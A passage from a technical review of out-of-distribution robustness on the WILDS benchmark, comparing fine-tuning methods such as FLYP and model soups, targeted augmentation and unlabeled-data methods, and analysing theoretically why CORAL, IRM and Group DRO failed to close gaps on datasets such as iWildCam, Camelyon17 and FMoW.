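| LP-FT | 49.7 | 34.7 | 15.0 | 68.4 | 40.4 |
| FLYP | 52.2 | 35.6 | 16.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |

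On iWildCam, FLYP beat plain fine-tuning by 4.1 points at familiar cameras but by only 0.6 at new ones, which is within the margin of error. The gap between familiar and new cameras therefore grew. On FMoW, FLYP gained 2.1 points in the worst region on later images and almost nothing on earlier ones. The reported FMoW results don't allow the same comparison in a single metric, because Goyal and colleagues specify worst-region accuracy only for the later images.

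All the fine-tuned models beat the original ERM score of 32.3% on FMoW, except the one in which only the classification layer was trained. Goyal and colleagues also chose their settings using ID validation data, rather than the OOD validation set used in the original benchmark.

It isn't clear why the contrastive loss works better. Many photos in a batch of 256 show the same species, and the loss penalizes matching a photo with another photo's caption even if that caption names the right animal. Correcting this lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a set of tissue patches. On iWildCam, training both networks with the ordinary loss gave scores 2 points lower ID and 0.6 points lower OOD than FLYP. Goyal and colleagues suggest, but don't establish, that the match with pretraining itself matters.

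### Averaging many fine-tuned models

Researchers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep the version with the best validation score. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, average the parameters of several versions instead:

θ_soup = (θ_1 + … + θ_k) / k.

The main recipe ranks the models by validation accuracy and starts with the best. It then adds each of the others to the average in turn, keeping a model only if validation accuracy does not fall. The result runs as fast as a single model.

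Averaging models' parameters works because models fine-tuned from the same starting point often end up in the same region of low loss. Suppose the loss is a² + b², and two models have parameters (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has a loss of 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 0.5. If a very high learning rate drives the models into separate regions, the average can be worse than either model.

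On ImageNet, a soup of CLIP models beat the best single model by 0.7 points on ordinary test photos and by an average of 2.9 points across five shifted test sets. On iWildCam, the ID and OOD gains over plain fine-tuning were about equal. The next table combines the original result with the leaderboard entries that Goyal and colleagues list. ABSGD weights training examples by their loss, PNASNet is a larger image classifier than ResNet-50, and CLIP-L is a large version of CLIP.

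| Model | Training | Macro F1, familiar cameras | Macro F1, new cameras | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ERM, original benchmark | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ABSGD | 47.5 | 33.0 | 14.5 |
| PNASNet | ERM | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 |
| CLIP-L | ERM | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
| CLIP-L | Model soup | 57.6 | 43.3 | 14.3 |
| CLIP-L, larger images | FLYP, averaged with the original CLIP weights | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 |

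From ABSGD to FLYP, macro F1 at new cameras rose by 13.0 points, but the gap between familiar and new cameras shrank by only 0.6 because scores at familiar cameras rose almost as much. This is still a large improvement for an ecologist, since FLYP does about as well at new cameras as the original model did at familiar ones.

The table doesn't show exactly how much each method contributed. The soup combined more than 70 models, and FLYP's 2.7-point lead over it may partly come from larger images. Differences in set-up also matter. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that CLIP-L with plain fine-tuning scored 55.6 at familiar cameras and 43.5 at new ones, where it did as well as the soup.

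Wortsman and colleagues also improved accuracy on FMoW with soups, but show the results only in a graph. In 2025, Crasto and Rolf reached 47.6% in FMoW's worst region with CLIP and ERM, well above FLYP's 41.3% with a medium-sized CLIP.

### Do pathology models still encode the hospital?

Pretraining had a much larger effect on the Camelyon17 gap. CLIP-L, fine-tuned by Gao and colleagues, scored 99.5% on ID validation patches and 96.0% at the test hospital, a gap of 3.5 points. The original ERM models, which had no pretraining, scored 93.2% and 70.3%, a gap of 22.9 points. The results were also much more stable, with a standard error of 0.2 points over five seeds, compared with 2.0 over ten seeds in 2021.

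Unlike CLIP, which is a general-purpose model, pathology foundation models learn from large collections of tissue images, and researchers then adapt them to particular diagnostic tasks. Hospitals differ in their staining and scanners, and *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten public models it tested strongly encoded which hospital an image came from, despite their varied training. The hospital was easier to predict from their features than the tissue source or cancer type.

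The study introduced a robustness index, which measures whether a model's features reflect biology more than the hospital an image came from. Biology dominates if, for example, the nearest neighbours of a tumour image are mostly tumours from other hospitals rather than other tissue from the same hospital. The hospital also affected predictions, because classifiers tended to confuse images with those of other classes from the same hospital.

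*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten models, including UNI2-h and Virchow2. It measures their robustness on PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres and draws partly on the CAMELYON slides.

These findings are compatible with CLIP's high accuracy on Camelyon17. A classifier can ignore information about the hospital if it doesn't help to predict the label in training. It is more likely to rely on that information when one hospital supplies most of the tumours and another most of the normal tissue, because the hospital then helps to predict the label. The robustness index also doesn't measure accuracy, so it can't show how well a pathology model would do at the WILDS test hospital.

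### Randomizing only the misleading features

Generic augmentation methods don't use knowledge of the task. RandAugment, for example, applies random rotations, colour changes and similar operations. Gao and colleagues instead designed augmentations for specific datasets after asking which differences between domains are useful.

Backgrounds in iWildCam differ between cameras in some ways that help identify the animal and some that don't. The position of a tree generally doesn't help, but the habitat does, since an elephant is very unlikely in a Guatemalan forest. A targeted augmentation randomizes details such as the tree's position while keeping the habitat. It cuts out each animal and pastes it onto another training background, using only backgrounds from cameras that have also photographed that species.

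One augmentation for Camelyon17 randomly changes the strength of the two dyes in each patch, so a model can no longer rely on a fixed level of brightness to recognize tumours. It leaves the shape of the cells unchanged because shape carries information about the disease, even when it varies between hospitals. For example, nearly half the patients at one training hospital have a later stage of cancer, while most at the other two have an earlier stage.

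Gao and colleagues explain the benefit with a linear model. Let D be the number of training domains and p the number of features that differ between domains. They compare each method's error on new domains with that of the best possible model. With unlimited data from each domain, the average excess error is

- at least C · (1 − D/p) with standard training, if D is less than p
- exactly C if the augmentation randomizes every feature that differs between domains
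- at most a quantity that shrinks roughly as (log D)/D with targeted augmentation, once D is large enough.

C is the excess error from ignoring the useful domain features. The paper's simulations use 505 domain-dependent features, of which 5 are useful. With those features and 243 domains, as in iWildCam, the bounds give an excess error of at least 0.52C for standard training and at most about 0.04C for targeted augmentation. With few domains, a model can memorize which tree goes with which habitat, and more photos from the same cameras don't correct this. Real networks aren't linear, so the figures only illustrate the argument.

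Each method had ten tuning runs on iWildCam in these experiments, which makes them fairer than the original comparison, where ERM had an advantage. All the networks in the table are conventional in size. The last row uses background swapping for iWildCam and stain changes for Camelyon17.

| Method | iWildCam, ID macro F1 | iWildCam, OOD macro F1 | Gap | Camelyon17, ID accuracy (%) | Camelyon17, OOD accuracy (%) | Gap |
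|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 | 16.3 | 89.3 | 65.2 | 24.1 |
| RandAugment | 48.9 | 33.3 | 15.6 | 94.9 | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| LISA | 45.4 | 29.6 | 15.8 | 91.0 | 73.6 | 17.4 |
| CORAL | 42.4 | 30.3 | 12.1 | 92.3 | 62.3 | 30.0 |
| IRM | 39.4 | 27.8 | 11.6 | 88.0 | 62.4 | 25.6 |
| Targeted augmentation | 50.2 | 36.5 | 13.7 | 96.7 | 90.5 | 6.2 |

Targeted augmentation had the highest ID and OOD scores on both datasets. On Camelyon17 it removed about three-quarters of the gap between the two scores. On iWildCam it raised macro F1 by 6.3 points at new cameras and 3.7 points at familiar ones, so the gap narrowed by 2.6 points. IRM again had the smallest iWildCam gap because its ID score was low. Its OOD score was 27.8, up from 15.1 in 2021, so poor tuning probably explains part of the earlier failure.

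Gao and colleagues also tested whether preserving the habitat matters by pasting animals onto backgrounds from any training camera. Macro F1 was 47.1 at familiar cameras and 34.7 at new ones, both lower than with the habitat-preserving version. But the gap between familiar and new cameras was smaller, at 12.4 points compared with 13.7, so choosing a method by its gap would have favoured the worse one.

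These gains depend on expert knowledge. Swapping backgrounds requires the outline of each animal and a record of which species each camera photographed. Changing the stain requires a model of how dyes colour tissue. Someone with a new kind of data would have to work out which differences between domains are misleading, and a wrong choice could destroy useful information.

The benefit is also smaller for a model with extensive pretraining, apparently because pretraining has already supplied much of the same robustness. With CLIP-L, background swapping raised macro F1 at new cameras from 43.5 to 45.5, and stain changes raised accuracy at the new hospital from 96.0% to 97.1%.

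### How WILDS 2.0 adds unlabeled data

Hospitals store many slides that no pathologist has annotated, and camera traps take far more photos than ecologists can label. WILDS 2.0 tests whether unlabeled data can make models more robust. Sagawa and colleagues provide unlabeled data from up to four kinds of domain: the training domains, the validation domains, the test domains, and extra domains with no labeled data. None of the unlabeled examples appear in the labeled test sets.

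The source of the unlabeled data depends on what would be realistic for each application. Camelyon17 has 600,030 unlabeled patches from the test hospital, and FMoW has 173,208 unlabeled images from the test years. iWildCam has 819,120 unlabeled photos from 3,215 extra cameras, but none from the test cameras. A method that uses data from the test hospital solves an easier problem than one that must work there immediately, because the model can be retrained on images collected there before it is used.

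Sagawa and colleagues tested three families of methods:

- Domain-invariant methods make the features of labeled and unlabeled data more alike. CORAL is one of them. DANN, the other, trains a second classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart and penalizes features that let it succeed.
- Self-training methods label the unlabeled data with the model's own predictions and train on the results. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch update these labels in every batch, and FixMatch also trains the model to give a heavily altered image the same label as a lightly altered one. Noisy Student finishes training one model before using it to label data for the next.
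- Self-supervised methods pretrain on another task that needs no labels. SwAV learns to assign altered versions of an image to the same cluster, and masked language modelling predicts missing words.

The researchers tuned each method on each dataset using the OOD validation set, and ran more than 600 experiments. The table gives ID scores followed by OOD scores for four image datasets. FMoW's scores are for the worst region. All the methods except the first used data augmentation.

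| Method | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 | PovertyMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no augmentation | 46.7 / 30.6 | 59.3 / 33.7 | 85.8 / 70.8 | 0.65 / 0.50 |
| ERM | 47.0 / 32.2 | 60.6 / 34.8 | 90.6 / 82.0 | 0.66 / 0.49 |
| CORAL | 40.5 / 27.9 | 58.9 / 34.1 | 90.4 / 77.9 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| DANN | 48.5 / 31.9 | 57.9 / 34.6 | 86.9 / 68.4 | 0.50 / 0.33 |
| Pseudo-Label | 47.3 / 30.3 | 60.9 / 33.7 | 91.3 / 67.7 | – |
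| FixMatch | 46.3 / 31.0 | 58.6 / 32.1 | 91.3 / 71.0 | 0.54 / 0.30 |
| Noisy Student | 47.5 / 32.1 | 61.3 / 37.8 | 93.2 / 86.7 | 0.61 / 0.42 |
| SwAV | 47.3 / 29.0 | 61.8 / 36.3 | 92.3 / 91.4 | 0.60 / 0.45 |

Only Noisy Student and SwAV beat ERM on Camelyon17 and FMoW, and nothing beat it on iWildCam or PovertyMap. The clearest success was SwAV on Camelyon17, where accuracy at the new hospital rose by 9.4 points, the gap shrank from 8.6 points to 0.9, and the standard deviation across seeds fell from 7.4 points to 2.0. On FMoW, Noisy Student raised worst-region accuracy by 3.0 points, but a gap of 23.5 points remained.

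Augmentation alone accounts for more than half of the improvement on Camelyon17. It raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, probably because its colour changes resemble differences in staining. Gao and colleagues used knowledge of how hospitals differ to design stain changes, and a model trained with them reached 90.5% without any images from the test hospital. That is about the same as SwAV, which used 600,000 unlabeled patches.

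These methods rely on augmentation, and none clearly beat ERM on the four datasets missing from the table, which lacked suitable augmentations. Cropping, a standard image augmentation, can remove wheat heads that the model has to find in GlobalWheat photos, and augmentation for molecules and text was poorly developed. Noisy Student scored 49.3% on GlobalWheat, against 50.5% for ERM, and 27.5% on OGB-MolPCBA, against 28.3%. Further pretraining on unlabeled text left scores on CivilComments and Amazon about the same or slightly lower.

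Faulty code is unlikely to explain these results. Sagawa and colleagues ran the same methods on a standard test in which models learn from photos and then classify sketches, and all but CORAL beat ERM. FixMatch did very well on that test but scored 11 points below ERM on Camelyon17. The researchers suggest that updating the model's own labels in every batch may do harm, since early mistakes can become training data before the model has learned the task.

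### What labels for the same data would have achieved

For four datasets, the researchers had the true labels of the "unlabeled" data. Training with ERM on those labels gives an estimate of how much an ideal method might gain from the unlabeled data.

| Dataset | Source of the added data | ERM, ID / OOD | ERM with added labels, ID / OOD | Change in OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Extra cameras | 47.0 / 32.2 | 54.6 / 44.0 | +11.8 |
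| FMoW | Test years | 60.6 / 34.8 | 65.4 / 58.7 | +23.9 |
| CivilComments | Extra comments | 89.8 / 66.6 | 89.9 / 69.4 | +2.8 |
| Amazon | Test reviewers | 72.0 / 54.2 | 73.6 / 56.4 | +2.2 |

On FMoW, the labels reduced the gap from 25.8 to 6.7 points. Noisy Student, which used the same images without labels, produced only about an eighth of the OOD gain. The fully labeled score of 58.7% is far above the 48.6% from the original mixed-to-test comparison, which kept the training set the same size. That comparison may have understated how well a model can do on later images, although some of the difference comes from having more data.

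The small gain on CivilComments suggests that, as on Amazon, more labels of the same kind would do little to help the people the models serve worst.

On iWildCam, labeled photos from thousands of extra cameras raised ResNet-50's macro F1 at the test cameras to 44.0 and reduced the gap from 14.8 to 10.6 points. Plain fine-tuning of CLIP-L reached 43.5 with only the official training labels, and FLYP reached 46.0. The fully labeled score of 44.0 is therefore an estimate for ResNet-50, not an upper limit for the dataset.

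## Why did the gaps persist?

No single cause explains the results on all ten datasets. Two weaknesses of the early robustness methods follow from simple mathematics. Making domains look alike lowers accuracy if they contain different mixes of labels, and eight examples per domain are too few to measure how domains differ. But neither weakness predicts well where the methods lost the most accuracy. The evidence better supports a third explanation, that these methods can reduce a model's reliance on misleading information but can't supply information it lacks. On several datasets, part of the gap may also have little to do with the distribution shift.

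### Matching features when the labels differ

CORAL rewards a model for giving different domains similar features. Suppose cows appear in 90% of the photos from camera A and 10% of those from camera B. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both cameras, any classifier that uses only those features must label the same share of photos "cow" at both. Call this share p. The classifier is then wrong on at least |0.9 − p| of the photos at camera A and |p − 0.1| of those at camera B. Whatever the value of p,

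|0.9 − p| + |p − 0.1| ≥ 0.8.

Suppose 90% of the photos at camera A show cows, but only 10% at camera B do. If the classifier labels 90% of the photos at each camera "cow" (p = 0.9), it could be perfect at camera A, but it would mistake at least 80 of every 100 photos at camera B for cows. With p = 0.5, it would be wrong at least 40% of the time at both. In each case the two error rates add up to at least 80%. Always answering "cow" gives a total of 100%, so perfect matching leaves little room to do better than that.

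Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the same result for two groups of people. If the share of images that the classifier labels "cow" may differ by up to δ between the cameras, the minimum falls to 0.8 − δ, so partial matching reduces the conflict.

A more general bound comes from Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*:

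error_A + error_B ≥ ½ · (d_labels − d_features)².

Here d_labels is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two domains' labels, and d_features is the same distance between their features. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound applies when d_labels is at least as large as d_features. For the two cameras, d_labels is 0.73, so perfectly matched features give a minimum of only 0.27. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest.

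They also trained DANN, another method that makes domains look alike, to transfer between three sets of digit images with different mixes of digits. In all four transfers they show, accuracy on the new set rose quickly and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the original set kept improving. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

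One remedy is to match the features separately for each label, so that cows look alike at both cameras and so do the other photos. This works only if the model stops matching the overall distributions. Let a(z) be the frequency of feature value z among cows and b(z) its frequency among other photos. Matching both ways requires

0.9·a(z) + 0.1·b(z) = 0.1·a(z) + 0.9·b(z),

which is true only if a(z) = b(z). The features then contain no information about whether a photo shows a cow. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives this result for fairness between groups.

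The conflict is therefore real, but CORAL's results don't follow the pattern it predicts.

| Dataset | Label mix in the training domains | CORAL's OOD score minus ERM's (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Half tumour at every hospital | −10.8 |
| RxRx1 | Nearly the same in every batch | −1.5 |
| iWildCam | Very different between cameras | +1.8 |

CORAL fell furthest behind ERM where the label mixes were equal across domains, and did slightly better than ERM where they differed greatly. One reason the differing mixes didn't hurt it more may be that it matches only the means and covariances of features, and only as closely as the penalty weight requires. Matching features across cameras with different label mixes may still have contributed to CORAL's 3.5-point loss on iWildCam at cameras seen in training. It can't explain Group DRO's losses, because Group DRO doesn't match features.

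Matching features can also fail when the domains have the same mix of labels. Zhao and colleagues construct two domains, each divided equally between two classes, that a simple rule classifies perfectly. Shifting one domain onto the other makes their features identical but aligns each class with the opposite one. Any classifier's error rates on the two domains then add up to exactly 1. In WILDS, labels from the training hospitals would reveal such a mix-up among those hospitals, but nothing prevents one at the test hospital. This could explain CORAL's low score on Camelyon17, though that is conjecture.

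### What eight examples can measure

By default, CORAL and IRM see eight examples from each domain in a minibatch. Suppose each of the k features has variance σ², and let n be the number of examples per domain. The difference between the means that CORAL measures is, on average,

(true squared difference between the means) / k + 2σ²/n.

The second term comes entirely from sampling, and with eight examples it equals 0.25σ². If the true means differ by a quarter of a standard deviation on every feature, the first term is 0.0625σ², so four-fifths of the measured difference is noise.

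Covariances are even harder to estimate. In a sample of eight photos, two unrelated features typically have a correlation of about 0.38, positive or negative. Eight photos can also show variation in at most seven independent directions, while the iWildCam model has about 2,000 features.

More training steps don't remove the problem, because the sampling term is always positive. The model can reduce this term by making its features vary less, but some of that variation distinguishes one species or molecule from another. This is consistent with CORAL's failure to learn the training data on OGB-MolPCBA. However, the noise doesn't have to harm accuracy, because a network can also lower the penalty without changing any prediction by shrinking all its features and enlarging the weights of its last layer to compensate.

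Estimates of IRM's penalty are noisy even in a very simple case. In the earlier example of impalas at a waterhole, the average gradient at the first camera is −0.16, so its penalty should be 0.0256. If the program divides eight waterhole photos into two groups of four and multiplies the groups' average gradients, the estimate is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.079, about three times the penalty. Averaging the estimates from about ten such minibatches from the same camera would bring the noise down to the size of the penalty.

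Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, call IRM "extremely fragile to sampling". They also show that its practical version can do worse than ERM on simple problems even with unlimited data, so larger minibatches would not completely fix IRM.

Penalties estimated from few examples per domain are necessarily noisy, but the effect of this noise on the WILDS scores is unproven. It could be tested directly by training the same model with 8, 32 and 128 examples per domain and comparing the scores. Noisy penalties can't fully explain the gaps, because Group DRO adds no penalty of this kind and still scored 6.9 points below ERM on RxRx1 and 7.1 points below on iWildCam.

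### Penalties tuned towards zero

Tuning often selected the smallest penalty weight available, which makes CORAL and IRM similar to ERM with equal sampling of domains. This explains well why their scores were so close to ERM's. With a weight of 0.1, CORAL scored within 0.6 points of ERM on FMoW and within 0.01 on PovertyMap. The best evidence comes from CivilComments, where the same sampling without a penalty did about as well as CORAL and IRM.

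However, CORAL lost 10.8 points on Camelyon17 and 9.3 on OGB-MolPCBA even with the smallest weight, 0.1. Equal sampling may have caused some of these losses.

The search selected light penalties because heavier ones did worse on the validation data. Tuning towards zero therefore explains why a method ended up resembling ERM, but not why its penalty was unhelpful.

### Misleading features that training can't expose

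IRM can reject a misleading feature only if its relation to the label changes between training domains in a way that no single classifier can accommodate. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many domains this takes. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label everywhere, while d_e others, called environmental features, vary between domains. If the model is linear and the data are unlimited, the best solution to IRM's objective ignores the environmental features if and only if

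number of training domains > d_e.

Suppose a tumour detector measures two aspects of staining, with the same amount of random variation in each. At hospital A, tumour patches average +3 on the first and +1 on the second, and normal patches average −3 and −1. At hospital B, these averages are swapped, so tumour patches average +1 and +3, and normal patches average −1 and −3. Each aspect's averages differ between the hospitals, but the sum of the two aspects averages +4 for tumours and −4 for normal tissue at both. Among classifiers that use only the sum, the same one is therefore best at both hospitals, so IRM does not rule out using the sum.

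At a new hospital where tumours average +1 on one feature and −3 on the other, the sum is −2 for tumours and +2 for normal tissue, so the classifier gets most patches wrong. Including that hospital in training would have exposed the problem. With dozens of environmental features, three training hospitals would not be enough to expose it.

Adding training domains guarantees less for neural networks, because they aren't linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only stable features on inputs near the training data and behaves like ERM on other inputs. With 100 environmental features and one choice of the theorem's settings, it differs from the ideal model on fewer than four in a million training examples, so the difference barely changes IRM's penalty. In a domain far enough from the training domains, the model makes the same predictions as ERM on almost every example. The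 theorem proves that such a model exists but doesn't show that training would find it.

The WILDS scores don't show a simple effect of the number of domains. IRM lost 6.1 points on Camelyon17, which has three training hospitals, and 11.6 points on OGB-MolPCBA, which has 44,930 training scaffolds. The theory also assumes that every domain has the same mix of labels. That mix clearly differs between camera traps, so no single classifier is best at every camera.

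### Information that is missing from the training data

A training penalty can make a model ignore stain differences among three hospitals, but it provides no information about a fourth hospital's stain or about method names that appear only in a new code repository. This missing information would explain why the more successful approaches added some, such as random stain changes on Camelyon17, labelled photos from extra cameras on iWildCam and coordinates on PovertyMap.

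The Camelyon17 result is the most convincing of these. The models trained on the same three hospitals and were tested on the same fourth one, so the improvement came from knowledge of how stains can vary. The iWildCam improvement is less specific to new cameras, because extra labelled photos also helped at familiar ones.

Unfamiliar conditions don't always do harm, though. According to the GlobalWheat metadata, a tractor carried the camera in 11 of the 21 test sessions but in none of the training sessions. The mixed-to-test gaps that Koh and colleagues report for each session average 12.2 points for the tractor sessions and 15.2 for the other ten. The unfamiliar equipment therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the loss, although the sessions also differ in location and wheat variety. To show that missing information causes a gap, researchers need to identify the information and test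 whether supplying it narrows the gap, as they did with stains.

### Harder test data and noisy labels

A gap can remain even after a method has dealt with the shift if the test data are harder. In mixed-to-test comparisons, adding data from the test distribution to training clearly improved scores on RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW and PovertyMap, so harder test data probably don't explain the whole gap on these datasets. On GlobalWheat, however, about half of the drop from European photos to test photos remained even with the added data. A smaller check on Camelyon17, which added one slide to training, also suggests that the shift itself lowered scores.

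Wrong labels can't explain why ERM scores only 29.9% on the RxRx1 test set in WILDS. Koh and colleagues report that the top entrants in a 2019 competition on the original RxRx1 data reached nearly perfect accuracy on the same batches. The entrants had an easier problem, with six image channels instead of three and one combined prediction for the two photos of each well. They also used labelled control wells from the test batches, and some exploited the fact that the same groups of 277 treatments always share a plate.

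The original benchmark has no mixed-to-test results for iWildCam, Py150, OGB-MolPCBA, CivilComments or Amazon, so harder test data could have caused the gaps on these datasets, though this is unlikely on Py150. In OGB-MolPCBA, the share of positive results is similar in the training and test sets, so a difference in that share does not explain the gap, but other differences between the sets might.

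Amazon is the clearest case of a gap that mostly isn't due to new domains, since even training on the test reviewers' own ratings barely narrowed it.

Difficult test examples and label noise can explain why a gap remains, but not why CORAL, IRM and Group DRO often scored below ERM, since all four methods were evaluated on the same examples.

### Would better tuning or finer domain labels change the verdict?

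The strongest argument for the robustness methods is that WILDS tested them badly. ERM received more careful tuning, and the domain labels were often coarse or unrelated to the groups used in the official score. Koh and colleagues, who introduced WILDS, note that IRM and Group DRO depend heavily on the choice of domains.

Better tuning helps, but it is unlikely on its own to make methods such as IRM and CORAL outperform ERM. When Gao and colleagues tuned every method equally in 2023, IRM did much better on iWildCam than in the original benchmark but still trailed ERM. CORAL only matched ERM on iWildCam, and both methods scored below ERM on Camelyon17. The 2026 comparison by Jiang and colleagues supports the same conclusion, although its weak iWildCam baseline makes it less conclusive.

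The evidence on domain labels is more favourable. In 2025, Crasto and Rolf used the groups on which WILDS scores models as the domains for training. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO then did slightly better than ERM in FMoW's worst region, but not on PovertyMap. Giving the model each image's coordinates helped more on both datasets. Finer domain information can therefore help, but the best results came from models that also used it to make predictions.

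Finer labels also leave fewer examples in each domain. OGB-MolPCBA's scaffolds are already too small for a reliable penalty, but Camelyon17 has enough data for finer labels. Its metadata include the slide each patch came from, which the original baselines didn't use. Treating slides as domains would increase the number of training domains from 3 to 30 and still leave about 10,000 patches in each. If slides from the same hospital vary enough in staining, models trained with IRM or CORAL might learn to ignore that variation. If they don't, the extra labels would add little, because the training data would still cover only three hospitals' ways of preparing tissue.
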